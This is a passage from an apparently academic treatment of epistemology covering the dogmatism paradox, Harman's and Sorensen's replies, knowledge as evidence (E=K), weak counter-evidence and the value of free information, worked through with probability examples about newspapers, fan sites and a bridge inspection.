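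The new axiom seems too strict. Suppose the third suspect had a probability of 14/16 until an alibi cleared him, and the alibi then collapses. The detective should go back to 14/16, but the axiom would forbid this. To find the right probabilities, she needs to know her probabilities from before the alibi as well as her current ones.

### Choosing a rule

| Rule | Contamination if the log shows "low" | Contamination if the assistant is a liar | What Jane must supply |
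|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditionalization | undefined | 0.9 | what she has learned |
| Jeffrey's rule, applied to the readings | about 0.12 | 0.86 | her new credence in each reading |
| Skyrms's diary | 0.1 | 0.5 | which entries to delete |
| Titelbaum's rule | 0.1 | 0.5 | what she is certain of each day |
| Rescorla's rule | 0.1 | 0.9 | conditional credences for every reading |
| Levi's contraction | 0.1 | 0.5 | which beliefs to give up |

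Ordinary conditionalization is enough when someone becomes certain of something new, has no reason to withdraw anything, and keeps the same conditional credences. *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* describes Jeffrey's rule as suitable when conditional credences stay fixed but experience doesn't produce certainty, as with the vase in dim light. Rescorla's rule is the natural choice when one exact measurement replaces another.

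When a source loses credibility, the diary is the most practical of these methods, and it also fits E=K best. Titelbaum's rule is useful if Jane has a reliable record of her credences on some earlier day but can't reconstruct her original ones. Either method works better if Jane has noted the source of each item, as with Meera's umbrella, because she can then tell from the news about the assistant which other readings to check.

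## Whether knowing something licenses disregarding strong counter-evidence

After reading *The Guardian*, Jack knows that Manchester United won. Suppose he reasons before opening *The Times*: "United won, so any report that they lost is misleading. I shouldn't take misleading reports seriously, so if *The Times* reports that they lost, I'll ignore it." Each step looks reasonable, but people could use the same reasoning to ignore all evidence against anything they know.

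Saul Kripke presented this paradox in a lecture at Cambridge in 1972, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*. Gilbert Harman put it into print in *Thought* (1973) and credited it to Kripke, whose own version came out only in 2011. Harman's argument has four steps:

1. I know h.
2. So I know that any evidence against h is misleading.
3. I should disregard evidence that I know is misleading.
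4. So I may disregard all future evidence against h.

Step 1 is an assumption. Step 2 uses closure. Misleading evidence is evidence against something true, so h entails that any evidence against h is misleading, and anyone who knows h can deduce this. Step 3 slightly strengthens Entitlement, which only permits me to disregard such evidence.

Step 4 applies this permission to each new piece of evidence as it arrives. Sharon and Spectre point out in *Dogmatism Repuzzled* that this requires closure again, because I have to deduce that the particular report is misleading. It also assumes that when the report arrives, I will still know that evidence against h is misleading.

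### What the argument covers

Borges (2015) points out in *On synchronic dogmatism* that people can't help hearing what others tell them. In this argument, then, disregarding evidence means hearing it without letting it lower one's confidence, and the dogmatist claims that this is permissible.

The known proposition also has to be about a definite time. *The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone* (Simpson 2024) describes Tammy, who knows that her car is in the driveway. Her husband, who is always honest, then moves it to the street and tells her so. His true report isn't evidence against what Tammy knew, which was that the car was in the driveway a few minutes earlier.

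Borges adds that the argument applies only to rebutting evidence. The warning that Suzy's friend gave her about the red lamp is undercutting evidence. Even if Suzy knows that the object is red, she can't deduce that her friend is wrong about the lamp. So the dogmatist's argument doesn't show that she may ignore the warning.

The paradox matters even to people who aren't tempted to be dogmatic, because a sceptic can use it to argue against knowledge. Baumann (2013), in *Knowledge And Dogmatism*, sets out the argument. If people know something, they may ignore all evidence against it as misleading. But nobody may ever ignore evidence against their beliefs in this way. Therefore nobody knows anything. Baumann traces this argument to a 1975 book by Peter Unger.

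According to Borges, Kripke had a narrower target, since he thought dogmatism followed from theories on which knowledge must rule out every possibility of error. E=K is close to such a theory. Once Jack knows that United won, the probability that they lost is 0, so a report that they lost is certain to be misleading. E=K therefore seems to support the dogmatist.

### Harman's reply

Harman accepts that Jack, before he opens *The Times*, knows that any report of a United defeat is misleading. But he denies that Jack can rely on this later, because "getting that further evidence can change what I know". When Jack reads that United lost, he stops knowing that they won, and so no longer knows that reports of a defeat are misleading. He would need both this knowledge and the report to conclude that *The Times* is wrong, but he never has them at the same time.

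The reply fits with recomputing probabilities after a loss of knowledge. Suppose United had a 0.5 probability of winning beforehand, a draw was impossible, and each newspaper independently reports the right result 99% of the time.

| Jack's evidence | Probability that United won | Probability that *The Times* is wrong, given that it reports a defeat |
|---|---|---|
| neither paper | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| *The Guardian*'s report, but not the result itself | 0.99 | 0.5 |
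| *The Guardian*'s report and the result itself | 1 | 1 |
| both papers' reports, but not the result itself | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Given E=K, Jack is in the third row before he opens *The Times*, because he knows the result as well as what *The Guardian* said. The 1 in the last column is the dogmatist's second step expressed as a number. If ordinary conditionalization were the only rule for changing probabilities, Jack would stay in that row whatever *The Times* said, and the dogmatist would be right.

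On Harman's account, reading *The Times* removes the result from Jack's evidence. Ur-prior conditionalization then puts him in the last row:

(0.5 × 0.99 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.99) = 0.5.

The two newspapers are equally reliable and contradict each other, so neither result is more probable. Jack has no more reason to ignore *The Times* than to ignore *The Guardian*.

Most epistemologists accepted Harman's reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But the reply requires the new evidence to destroy the knowledge, and doesn't explain how the evidence does so. This was already hard to explain in the case of Fred's red draws. If Lasonen-Aarnio is right that a stubborn person may go on knowing, a stubborn Jack could stay in the third row while reading *The Times*, and Harman's reply wouldn't apply to him. It also wouldn't apply if the evidence were too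 weak to destroy anyone's knowledge.

### Sorensen's parked car

Roy Sorensen developed the reply in *Dogmatism, Junk Knowledge and Conditionals* (1988). A man has just parked his car and remembers where he left it. He deduces, and so by closure knows, the conditional "If Doug says that my car is not where I left it, Doug's report is misleading." Doug, a reliable colleague, then tells him that a car just like his has been towed away. It seems the man can now combine the conditional with what Doug said and conclude that Doug's report is misleading. He could dismiss a call from the towing company in the same way, and even the empty space he finds when he goes to look.

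Sorensen answers that the man did know the conditional, but stops knowing it when he hears Doug's report. His reason for believing it was that the car was where he had left it, and the report destroys his knowledge of that. Sorensen calls this knowledge of the conditional junk knowledge, since the man has it but can never use it to conclude that the report is misleading.

Sorensen uses Frank Jackson's theory of conditionals to explain how someone can know an "if" sentence that he can't use. On this theory, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false or B is true, so a person can have excellent reason to believe it just because A is almost certainly false. For example, someone who says "If he comes to the party, I'll dance in the street with my underwear on my head" means that he won't come, and nobody expects the dance if he does.

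A conditional is robust, in Jackson's sense, if it would still be probable after one learned that its "if" part was true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a child who knows that if the dictionary spells the month after January "February", that spelling is correct. Looking the word up doesn't make the child doubt the dictionary, so the child learns how to spell the month.

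"If *The Times* reports a defeat, it is wrong" is not robust for Jack. Suppose his only evidence is that *The Guardian* reported a win. On Jackson's theory, the conditional is false only if United lost and *The Times* says so, so the conditional's probability is 1 − (0.01 × 0.99), or 0.9901. But if Jack learns that *The Times* does report a defeat, the conditional's probability falls to 0.5.

People sometimes have good grounds for setting evidence aside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an auditor who expects someone to give him a biased list of facts. If he has evidence of the bias, he can discount the list when it arrives, because receiving it doesn't weaken that evidence. Similarly, Jack might learn that *The Times* had mistakenly printed a report of United's defeat before the match. The paper would have reported a defeat whatever happened, so its report would leave the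 probability of a win at 0.99, even if *The Guardian*'s report were Jack's only evidence of a win. Jack would be discounting the report because of what he knew about *The Times*, not because he believed United had won.

### Hawthorne's two newspapers

John Hawthorne used Sorensen's idea to defend closure. Jack's case comes from Hawthorne, though in the original the fan reads *The Times* first. Suppose that after reading *The Guardian*, Jack also knows that *The Times* will have reported a result. He can then deduce that either both papers correctly reported a win or *The Times* made a mistake. By closure he knows this, but most people hesitate to say so.

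Sharon and Spectre quote Hawthorne's version of closure, which requires a person to keep their knowledge of the premise throughout the deduction. Jack meets this condition when he deduces the "either/or" statement. He wouldn't meet it if he later tried to use the statement to show that *The Times* was wrong, because he would have to learn that *The Times* hadn't reported a win, and he would then lose the knowledge he started from.

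Hawthorne therefore thinks that Jack knows the "either/or" statement, but that it is junk. Such a statement is junk for someone who would, or at least should, give it up if they came to believe that one of its parts was false. In Hawthorne's view, people hesitate because they confuse having knowledge with having knowledge they can use.

This explanation is plausible, since there is rarely any point in mentioning a fact nobody could use. But it assumes that Jack has the knowledge.

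### Sharon and Spectre's objection

Sharon and Spectre think that Harman and his followers deal with the wrong part of the paradox. They agree that once Jack has read *The Times*, he can't dismiss it. But they find it hard to believe that he knew beforehand, having read only one newspaper, that any contrary report would be misleading. They object that on Harman's view, counter-evidence threatens knowledge only once someone has acquired it.

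They accept that Sorensen's explanation is convincing in the car case, but argue that it doesn't cover every case. Doug can't tell the man that his car has gone without the man hearing about it, and Doug hasn't said anything yet when the man forms his belief about what would follow if Doug said this. But *The Times* has already printed its mistake, and Jack doesn't know.

According to Sharon and Spectre, this means Jack's belief in his conditional depends on a falsehood. He thinks *The Times* is reliable, so he believes that if it reports a defeat, United probably lost. He also believes that if it reports a defeat, the report is wrong. He can consistently believe both only if he thinks *The Times* hasn't reported a defeat, which is false.

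This resembles Edmund Gettier's cases, in which people have good reasons for a true belief but don't have knowledge. In an example from Harman, Mr Nogot convinces Mary that he owns a Ford, and she infers that one of her friends owns a Ford. Nogot's car has just been repossessed, but another friend, Mr Havit, owns a Ford, so Mary's conclusion is true even though she doesn't know it. Harman's explanation is that reasoning can't produce knowledge if it essentially involves a false conclusion.

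Not every false belief prevents knowledge in this way. Someone who has seen a great many black ravens, a few of which were fakes, can still know that all ravens are black. To identify the false beliefs that do prevent knowledge, Sharon and Spectre ask how the person would respond to learning the truth. The raven-watcher would still believe that all ravens are black, but Mary would stop claiming to know that a friend owned a Ford, and Jack would give up his conditional.

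This test seems to prove too much. If Jack found out what *The Times* had printed, he would also stop claiming to know that United won, yet Sharon and Spectre accept that he knows it. They reply that his evidence for the result is just *The Guardian*'s report, whereas his justification for the conditional includes the false belief about *The Times*. But Jack could deduce the conditional directly from "United won" without thinking about what *The Times* had printed. They answer that he would still rely on the false belief, because he thinks *The Times* is unlikely to make a mistake.

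The numbers partly support them. Given only *The Guardian*'s report, the conditional has a probability of 0.9901. Of this, 0.9802 comes from possibilities in which *The Times* doesn't report a defeat, and only 0.0099 from possibilities in which it wrongly reports one. So nearly all of Jack's reason to believe the conditional is reason to believe that *The Times* agrees with *The Guardian*.

Harman could have answered differently. He held that a television broadcast Jill missed keeps her from knowing about the assassination. If an unread report in *The Times* has the same effect, Jack never knew that United won, and the case raises no problem about what he can deduce from the result. But a single newspaper's mistake is much less widespread than a national broadcast, and most people would say Jack does know the result.

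### Whether closure is to blame

Sharon and Spectre conclude that Harman's argument goes wrong by relying on closure. Jack can know the result from a report in one newspaper, but he can't know from it that an equally reliable paper would be wrong if it disagreed. So he knows that United won and can correctly deduce this conditional, but he doesn't know it. If this is right, the second step of Harman's argument fails, and we don't need the idea of junk knowledge to avoid the dogmatic conclusion.

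Borges replies that they have confused closure with a different principle, on which whatever supports a proposition also supports everything that proposition entails. Suppose someone sees a jar full of cookies. What they see supports "those are cookies" but seems not to support "those are not papier-mâché fakes", even though the first claim entails the second. On Borges's view, the person can still know that the cookies aren't fakes, because their reason for believing this can be the known fact that they are cookies. Similarly, the result can be Jack's reason for believing the conditional, even if *The Guardian*'s report couldn't support the conditional directly.

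*The Guardian*'s report does support the conditional, at least on Jackson's theory. Before Jack has read either paper, the probability that United lost and *The Times* says so is 0.5 × 0.99, or 0.495, so the conditional's probability is 0.505. *The Guardian*'s report raises that to 0.9901, but raises the probability that *The Times* is wrong, given that it reports a defeat, only from 0.01 to 0.5. Sharon and Spectre's claim sounds right if we imagine that *The Times* has reported a defeat and ask whether it is wrong. It is much less convincing about the conditional as Sorensen understands it, or about Hawthorne's "either/or" statement.

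This makes it harder to argue that Jack doesn't know the conditional on the grounds that his evidence is of the wrong kind. It doesn't prove that he knows it, since a high probability isn't enough for knowledge, as Lottie's ticket showed.

Abandoning closure would also affect much more than the newspaper case. Anyone who rejects it needs to explain why someone can come to know that a meeting has a quorum by deducing it from a head count, while Jack's deduction doesn't give him knowledge. Borges notes Robert Nozick's answer that a deduction produces knowledge only if the resulting belief still tracks the truth. But without closure, Jack could correctly make the very odd claim, "I know that United won, but I don't know that a paper saying they lost would be wrong."

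Supporters of E=K would gain little by giving up closure. As with Nadia's thousand claims, the conditional has a probability of 1 as long as Jack knows that United won, whether or not he knows the conditional itself. Rejecting closure lets them deny that Jack knows the conditional, but it doesn't change the probability that seemed to support the dogmatist. That probability changes only when Jack stops knowing that United won, so supporters of E=K still need Harman's reply.

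Simpson also rejects the second step, but for a different reason. Elena knows from her teacher that there is an exam tomorrow. She also realizes that if her trustworthy friend Bobbie told her the exam was off, she couldn't reasonably conclude that Bobbie was wrong. Simpson argues that realizing this is enough to keep Elena from knowing that all evidence against the exam is misleading, although she still knows that there is an exam. Harman could accept what Elena realizes but deny that it affects what she knows now, because it concerns a situation in which she has heard Bobbie's report and might no longer know about the exam.

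Vavova (2010), in *Rational Humility and Other Epistemic Killjoys*, proposes a more radical solution, on which knowing something doesn't automatically entitle a person to reason with it. Vavova describes a fire chief who knew that a house would collapse, though he couldn't say how he knew, and ordered his crew out just before it did. On this view, most of what people know is junk, in the sense that they aren't entitled to reason with it, and Jack may know that United won without being entitled to deduce anything from it. The proposal blocks the dogmatist's argument, but it is very hard to combine with E=K, since people should be able to reason from all their evidence.

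### Which questions Harman's reply settles

Harman's reply shows that if reading *The Times* destroys Jack's knowledge of the result, he may not then dismiss the report because he once knew the result. Most people probably have this situation in mind when they first hear the paradox.

Borges distinguishes this question from the question of what attitude Jack should take now towards evidence he may meet later. Harman's reply doesn't settle the second question, because Jack still has his knowledge when he considers it. He might, for example, decide in advance to ignore *The Times*, or not to read it. Borges thinks this second question is central to the paradox.

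Borges himself argues that knowing something is not enough to make it rational to disregard evidence against it. Jack's reason for disregarding the evidence has to be that he knows the result, and this can be his reason only if he knows that he knows it. Borges compares Jack without this second-order knowledge to someone who ignores a corrupt police officer's order without knowing that the law allows it. That person's reason for ignoring the order isn't that the law allows it, even though it does.

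Knowing that one knows something does not always justify disregarding counter-evidence either. In one of Borges's examples, Liz learns from a reliable television network that the US president's plane has crashed, and she knows that she knows this. Her neighbour, who hasn't heard the news, argues that it can't be true because plane crashes are so rare. Liz can reasonably set this argument aside. But if the network then withdraws its report as part of a government cover-up, Liz should take the withdrawal seriously, even though it is misleading, because it comes from the source she was relying on.

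Harman's reply explains the difference well. Liz keeps her knowledge after the neighbour's argument but loses it after the network's withdrawal, and she then no longer knows that she knows. So Borges's requirement is best understood as an addition to Harman's reply. It would forbid people who know something, but don't know that they know it, to dismiss counter-evidence on the basis of that knowledge.

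Baumann goes further and argues that knowing something never permits anyone to ignore evidence. He distinguishes a version of the paradox about permission from one about closure, and offers this claim as a solution to the first. It rejects the sceptic's first premise, that people may ignore evidence against what they know. It also applies to the stubborn Jack, whose case Harman's reply couldn't handle, because Jack may not ignore *The Times* even if he still knows that United won.

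The auditor considers how someone chose the facts on the biased list and concludes that the list makes no difference. He doesn't ignore it, so he isn't the counterexample he may appear to be. A harder problem for Baumann is that Entitlement is very plausible. If Jack still knows that the report in *The Times* is misleading, it is difficult to say why he should let it change his mind.

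## Weak counter-evidence that leaves the knowledge in place

After reading *The Guardian*, Jack looks at a small fan website that gets match results right three times in four, and it reports that United lost. The site is three times as likely to report a defeat if United lost (0.75) as if they won (0.25). On *The Guardian*'s report alone, the odds on a win were 99 to 1, a probability of 0.99. The site's report cuts the odds to 33 to 1, a probability of about 0.97.

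Many people would say Jack still knows that United won. If he does, Harman's reply doesn't help, because it works only when counter-evidence destroys the knowledge. Jack has both the knowledge and the report, so he can deduce that the report is misleading. By Entitlement, he may then disregard it and stay exactly as confident as before, yet it seems he should be a little less confident.

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio raised this puzzle in 2014. She argues that anyone who relies on Harman's reply must either give up Entitlement or accept some dogmatism. Giving up Entitlement is hard, because taking account of evidence one knows to be misleading seems like trusting someone one knows to be a pathological liar. She adds that if Entitlement is so plausible, perhaps we shouldn't assume that the dogmatist's original conclusion is false.

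Weak evidence adds up, so even a drop from 0.99 to 0.97 can matter. If five such sites independently report a defeat, the odds on a win fall to 99/243, a probability of about 0.29. Someone who disregarded each report as it came in would still be at 0.99. A defender of Entitlement can reply that Jack stops knowing the result at some point and must then take all the reports into account. But then his confidence may stay the same for the first report or two and fall all at once, which is not how gradually accumulating evidence seems to work.

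### What counts as disregarding evidence

The puzzle depends on what it means to disregard evidence. On one reading, a person disregards evidence by refusing to accept it. Lasonen-Aarnio finds this reading in Veber's *What do you do with misleading evidence?* (2004) and objects that it makes Entitlement too easy to reject. Nobody thinks that knowing the result entitles Jack to deny that the site reported a defeat. He can accept that it did and use the report as evidence about how careless the site is. Simpson gives the example of a man who knows he is typing but whose wife tells him he isn't. Her remark needn't make him doubt that he is typing, but it is excellent evidence that she can speak.

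On Lasonen-Aarnio's analysis, Jack disregards the report only if he leaves his credence that United won where it was. Continuing to believe that they won is not enough, because he would still believe it at a credence of 0.97, after giving the report its full weight. Ye (2015), in *Misleading Evidence and the Dogmatism Puzzle*, agrees that Entitlement has to cover both belief and credence. A large enough fall in credence can require someone to give up a belief, so it would be odd if they could ignore the evidence for one but not the other.

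In *The Toxin and the Dogmatist*, Beddor describes a simple model in which disregarding evidence in this way is always irrational. In the model, knowledge requires a credence of at least, say, 0.95, and people update by ordinary conditionalization. Everyone who reads the fan site has to lower their credence, but not everyone loses the knowledge. Someone who starts at 0.96 would fall to about 0.89 and lose it, while Jack falls from 0.99 to 0.97 and keeps it. Beddor thinks Entitlement looks less plausible once people notice that it conflicts with combining a credence threshold for knowledge with conditionalization.

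The model assumes that people can know things that have a probability below 1. As Beddor points out, it is therefore inconsistent with E=K.

### Weak evidence when the probability is 1

If Jack still knows that United won, then by E=K the result is still part of his evidence and has probability 1. The table compares this with the result's probability given the rest of his evidence, as more fan sites report a defeat.

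| Sites reporting a defeat | Probability of a win, leaving the result out of Jack's evidence | Probability of a win while Jack knows the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 1 |

Ye argues that this leads to dogmatism even without Entitlement. If the site's report doesn't make a win any less probable, Jack has no reason to become less confident of it. Ye concludes that we can solve the puzzle only if knowledge doesn't require probability 1.

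Allowing known propositions to have a probability below 1 also has a drawback, as an argument that Ye adapts from Ram Neta shows. Suppose Jack knows that United won, with a probability of 0.99 on his evidence, and someone has tossed a coin twenty times. The exact sequence that came up had a probability of about one in a million. Jack now learns only that either the coin produced that sequence or United lost, which is true because the coin did produce it. But on his earlier evidence a defeat was about 10,000 times as probable as the sequence, so the probability of a win falls to about 0.0001. A similar truth can be constructed for anything with a probability below 1, so there could always be true evidence that would destroy such knowledge. Ye accepts this result, but a supporter of E=K might count it as a reason to give known propositions probability 1.

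Since evidential probability isn't credence, a supporter of E=K can allow Jack a credence of 0.99 in a win. But this doesn't explain why his credence should then fall to 0.97. If the site's report matters, it has to change something other than the evidential probability of a win.

One candidate is the probability that Jack knows the result. In *Defeaters as Indicators of Ignorance*, Dutant and Littlejohn propose that a defeater is evidence that one isn't in a position to know something, and that belief becomes irrational when the probability of being in a position to know is too low. Weak evidence might lower this probability without making belief irrational. Williamson's cases of improbable knowing show that the probability of knowing a proposition can fall while the probability of the proposition stays at 1.

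Suppose there is a 98% chance that *The Guardian*'s reporter watched the match, and that otherwise the reporter guessed, with guesses right half the time. This gives the paper its 99% reliability. Suppose also that Jack knows the result only if the reporter watched. Given that United won, the odds that the reporter watched are 98 to 1, so the probability that Jack knows is about 0.99. The fan site's report doesn't change this, because if United won, the site made a mistake that was equally likely whether *The Guardian*'s reporter watched or guessed.

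A rumour that the reporter missed the train could lower the probability that Jack knows. If the rumour is three times as likely when the reporter guessed, that probability falls to 0.97 (odds of about 33 to 1), while the probability of a win stays at 1. So weak undercutting evidence can lower the probability that someone knows, but weak rebutting evidence, the kind the dogmatist wants to ignore, may leave it unchanged. The site's report could still lower the probability that Jack knows if he was unsure how much contrary evidence his knowledge can survive.

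The other candidate is how much further evidence it would take to destroy the knowledge. As a rough guide, suppose Jack loses his knowledge when the probability in the middle column falls below 0.95, which is odds of 19 to 1. Before he reads the fan site, his knowledge can survive a report that is up to 99/19 (about 5.2) times as likely if United lost. Afterwards the limit is 33/19 (about 1.7). The figures depend on the threshold, and the case of Fred's bag showed that we can't in general work out which knowledge a person loses by setting a proposition aside in this way. But on any such threshold, reading the fan site brings Jack closer to losing his knowledge.

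The report also stays in his evidence. If a second site then destroys his knowledge, ur-prior conditionalization uses both reports and gives a win a probability of 0.92. If he had discarded the first report because he knew it was misleading, he would get 0.97 instead. So E=K may allow him to leave the probability at 1 for now, but not to discard the report. This seems to be the best explanation a supporter of E=K can give of why weak evidence matters.

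### Rejecting Entitlement

Veber holds that people are not entitled to disregard evidence even when they know it is misleading. He worries that people often think they know things they don't. Anyone who adopts Entitlement as a rule will therefore also disregard evidence that they merely think is misleading.

For example, suppose 10,000 fans each read about a different match in a newspaper that is right 99% of the time, so 9,900 of them have the right result and 100 have the wrong one. They then look at fan sites like Jack's. The sites contradict the newspaper for 2,475 of the first group and 75 of the second, and all 2,550 of these people think they know the result. About 3% of them are wrong, so 0.97 is the right level of confidence for the group. A policy of staying at 0.99 would make them overconfident, which is a good reason not to adopt it. But Entitlement applies only to people who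 know, and a principle can be true even if people who try to follow it often go wrong.

Ye gives a reason for rejecting Entitlement that doesn't depend on anyone misapplying it. People sometimes believe what their evidence supports, as when they take a friend's word that he is ill, and sometimes use it to judge how probable something is. If one piece of evidence supports a claim and another counts equally against it, a sensible person takes both into account and suspends judgement. Evidence can be useful for judging probability even if what it supports is false.

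We may ignore evidence if we learn that it has no bearing on the question, for instance if the friend was drunk and would have said he was ill anyway. Ye argues that learning that evidence is misleading doesn't entitle us to ignore it in the same way. In Ye's example, you know that your friend Philip won't drown, because he is a champion swimmer. You then see him going into the gym to swim, which makes drowning very slightly more probable than if he had stayed at home. This evidence is misleading, since he won't drown, but there is nothing wrong with its quality. If you also knew that the tiles were slippery and that chemicals in the water were making people dizzy, it would make sense to tell him to be careful, though you still knew that he wouldn't drown.

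Knowing that evidence is misleading can sometimes reveal something about its quality. Ye imagines someone who reads in a very reliable newspaper that team A won a basketball game and is 0.9 confident that it did. A less reliable paper then reports that team B won. This lowers their confidence to 0.8, but they still know that team A won, so they infer that one of the second paper's few bad journalists must have made the story up. Ye says this inference can't bring their confidence all the way back to 0.9, because the explanation isn't certain either.

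They may not be able to go back at all. Suppose the explanation has a probability of 0.8. The probability that team A won is 0.9 if the explanation is right and, say, 0.4 if it is wrong. The overall probability that team A won is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8, the same as before. If they had allowed for the bad journalists when they first read the report, thinking about the journalists again gives no further reason to discount it.

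An obvious objection to Ye is that Jack knows that United won, so he would knowingly make his credence less accurate by lowering it. By the squared-error measure, lowering a credence in a truth from 0.99 to 0.97 raises the penalty from 0.0001 to 0.0009.

Ye replies that this reasoning proves too much, because it also implies that Jack should have raised his credence from 0.99 to 1 before he saw the fan site, and should do the same for everything else he knows. Ye traces the mistake to the idea that people should always choose what they know will turn out best. By that standard, they should also take deadly bets like the one on the clock. Ye thinks they should choose by expected result instead. If the probability of a win is 33/34, the expected penalty is about 0.0289 for a credence of 0.99 and 0.0285 for a credence of 33/34, so Jack does slightly better to lower his credence.

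This is a convincing answer if knowledge can have a probability below 1, but E=K rules that out. On E=K, a win has probability 1, so the expected penalty for lowering a credence equals the actual penalty, and the best credence is 1. The swimming example changes too, as Ye acknowledges. If the probability that Philip will drown is 0, seeing him go into the gym can't raise it.

According to Ye, Baumann rejects any licence to ignore evidence partly because a person may know that evidence is misleading without knowing that they know it, or may lack knowledge at some higher level. Ye objects that the swimming evidence would still count even if the person had this knowledge at every level. Also, no one has infinitely many levels of knowledge, so if ignoring evidence required them, nobody could ever ignore anything, not even the word of a friend who is certainly lying.

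### Keeping Entitlement

Simpson keeps Entitlement and thinks the point about Elena's exam solves the puzzle about weak evidence as well, since that puzzle also assumes that anyone who knows something can know that the evidence against it is misleading.

But Elena doubted because she couldn't reasonably dismiss Bobbie's word, which is strong evidence that she might receive. That may keep her from knowing that *all* evidence against the exam is misleading, but Jack needs to know only that one unreliable website is wrong. The site has reported a defeat and there was no draw, so it is wrong if and only if United won. Given the two reports, the probability that United won is 0.97, and so is the probability that the site is wrong. If that is high enough for Jack to know that United won, it is hard to see why he can't also know that the site is wrong. When *The Times* contradicted *The Guardian*,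 both probabilities fell to 0.5, and it was much easier to say that Jack knew neither.

Simpson accepts that people can sometimes dismiss weak evidence, and finds nothing puzzling in this. Someone who has studied the climate models, the scientific papers and the alternative explanations can conclude that the flimsy testimony of some oil executives is misleading, and needn't lower their credence that humans are causing climate change.

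Entitlement may not be what makes the example persuasive. If the executives would have said the same thing whatever the truth was, their testimony shouldn't change anyone's credence, even that of someone who doesn't know what is causing climate change. To test Entitlement, we need testimony that is at least slightly more likely if humans are *not* the cause. With such testimony, it is much less clear that a credence of 0.999 shouldn't change at all.

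Another way to keep Entitlement is to change what "misleading" means. In *Entitlement and misleading evidence*, Fantl (2022) proposes that evidence is misleading about a question only if it is irrelevant to that question. Evidence for a false answer may then not be misleading. If this is right, Jack can't deduce that the fan site's report is misleading just from United's having won, so Entitlement doesn't let him ignore the report.

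This fits ordinary usage quite well. Salow (2024) notes in *Fallibility and Dogmatism* that two people can agree that a statistic is misleading while disagreeing about the conclusion someone uses it to support. But the dogmatist can restate the argument without the word "misleading". Jack knows that the site's report is evidence against something true, and we still need to explain why he should let it lower his confidence in that truth.

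### Evidence and what one knows

Conee (2024), in *Knowledge without dogmatism*, argues that deferring to one's evidence is never dogmatic, and that knowledge never overrides or undercuts the justification that comes from evidence. On this view, the two reports justify Jack in having a confidence of 0.97, and his knowing the result doesn't justify anything higher.

The answer works only if the result isn't part of Jack's evidence. A supporter of E=K can accept Conee's principle and still reach the opposite conclusion, because on E=K the evidence Jack should defer to includes the fact that United won, so he should give that fact probability 1. We therefore can't use Conee's principle to settle whether Jack should become less confident until we have decided what his evidence is.

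### Lower confidence and lower resilience

Salow asks how taking the site's report into account would harm Jack, given that he goes on believing the truth. Doing so might lower his credence or make his belief less resilient, so that later evidence could more easily destroy it.

Salow thinks the first possibility raises no new puzzle. If people can fully believe something with a credence below 1, Jack was already in a strange position before he saw the site. He believed United had won, and so should have believed that a credence of 1 would be more accurate than his own 0.99. Anyone who holds this view of belief needs to explain how that can be rational. They might say that people shouldn't use their outright beliefs when they reason about their credences. In that case, Jack can't use his belief in a win to argue against lowering his credence to 0.97 either.

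This is close to Ye's reply about accuracy. It works well against anyone who defends Entitlement by arguing that lowering one's credence in a truth makes that credence less accurate, but less well against someone who finds Entitlement plausible in its own right, perhaps because of the comparison with a pathological liar.

Salow agrees that lower resilience raises a new puzzle, but thinks it can be treated in the same way as the puzzle about strong evidence. Lower resilience doesn't by itself make Jack's belief less accurate. It matters only if he later gets more evidence against a win which, together with the site's report, makes him give up the belief. Salow's answer then depends on Preservation, the principle that discovering something consistent with everything one justifiably believes leaves those beliefs justified. If Preservation is true, Jack should believe that he won't get such evidence.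 If it is false, he can accept that he might, but he should also think that if he does, United might well have lost, so giving up his belief needn't make him less accurate. For instance, if four fan sites reported a defeat, the probability of a win on the reports alone would be only 0.55.

A supporter of E=K can accept this reply, because it doesn't require knowledge to have a probability below 1. It also fits the idea that weak evidence makes Jack's knowledge easier to destroy without changing the probability of what he knows. But if no more reports ever come, the fan site's report never lowers the probability of a win. Anyone who is sure that Jack should be slightly less confident that evening, and that his confidence should match his evidence, therefore has a reason to reject E=K.

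## Whether to avoid counter-evidence or decide beforehand to ignore it

Before Jack opens *The Times*, he still knows that United won. Suppose he cares only about being right about the match. He could leave the paper unread, or decide in advance to ignore its report on United. If there were a pill that kept people's beliefs about football results from changing, he could take it.

Kripke's version of the paradox, in "On Two Paradoxes of Knowledge" (2011), is about decisions like these. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) sets out its steps. Like Harman's version, Kripke's starts with Jack knowing that United won and deducing that any evidence against this is misleading. Kripke then adds the premise that if someone knows a certain kind of action will have a certain consequence, and wants only to avoid that consequence, they should resolve now not to act in that way. For example, a man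 who knows that somebody outside will shoot him if he opens the door should resolve not to open it. Jack knows that if he lets evidence against a win change his mind, he will gain a false belief or at least lose a true one, so he should resolve now not to let it.

Borges shows how bad this advice can be with the example of someone who knows that their bicycle is chained up in the back yard. By Kripke's argument, this person should decide now to ignore a neighbour who drives past and sees no bicycle, and even a call from the police saying they have found it on the outskirts of town.

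Harman's reply doesn't help, because Jack makes these decisions before he reads *The Times*. Kripke himself reminded readers that he was discussing "a resolution to be made in advance". Harman's reply even strengthens the dogmatist's case, because Jack has an extra reason not to read the paper if reading it would destroy his knowledge.

### What a free test is worth

The best-known reason for looking at more evidence is the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 proof that, under certain assumptions, free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision.

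Suppose Omar can save time by driving his lorry over an old bridge. Let h be "the bridge will hold", and suppose h has a probability of 0.95. Crossing is worth 10 if the bridge holds and −100 if it doesn't, and the long way round is worth 0. The expected value of crossing is

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5.

Now suppose Omar can first get a free inspection that is right 90% of the time, whether or not the bridge will hold.

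| Result of the inspection | Probability of this result with h true | Probability of this result with h false | Probability of h after this result | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| favourable | 0.855 | 0.005 | 0.994 | cross |
| unfavourable | 0.095 | 0.045 | 0.68 | go round |

After an unfavourable result, crossing would be worth about −25, so Omar should go round and get 0. The expected value of having the inspection is therefore

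0.855 × 10 − 0.005 × 100 = 8.05.

The inspection is worth 3.55 to him, even though about two thirds of its unfavourable results are misleading. The misleading ones make him waste time on the long road, but the correct ones save him from a much larger loss.

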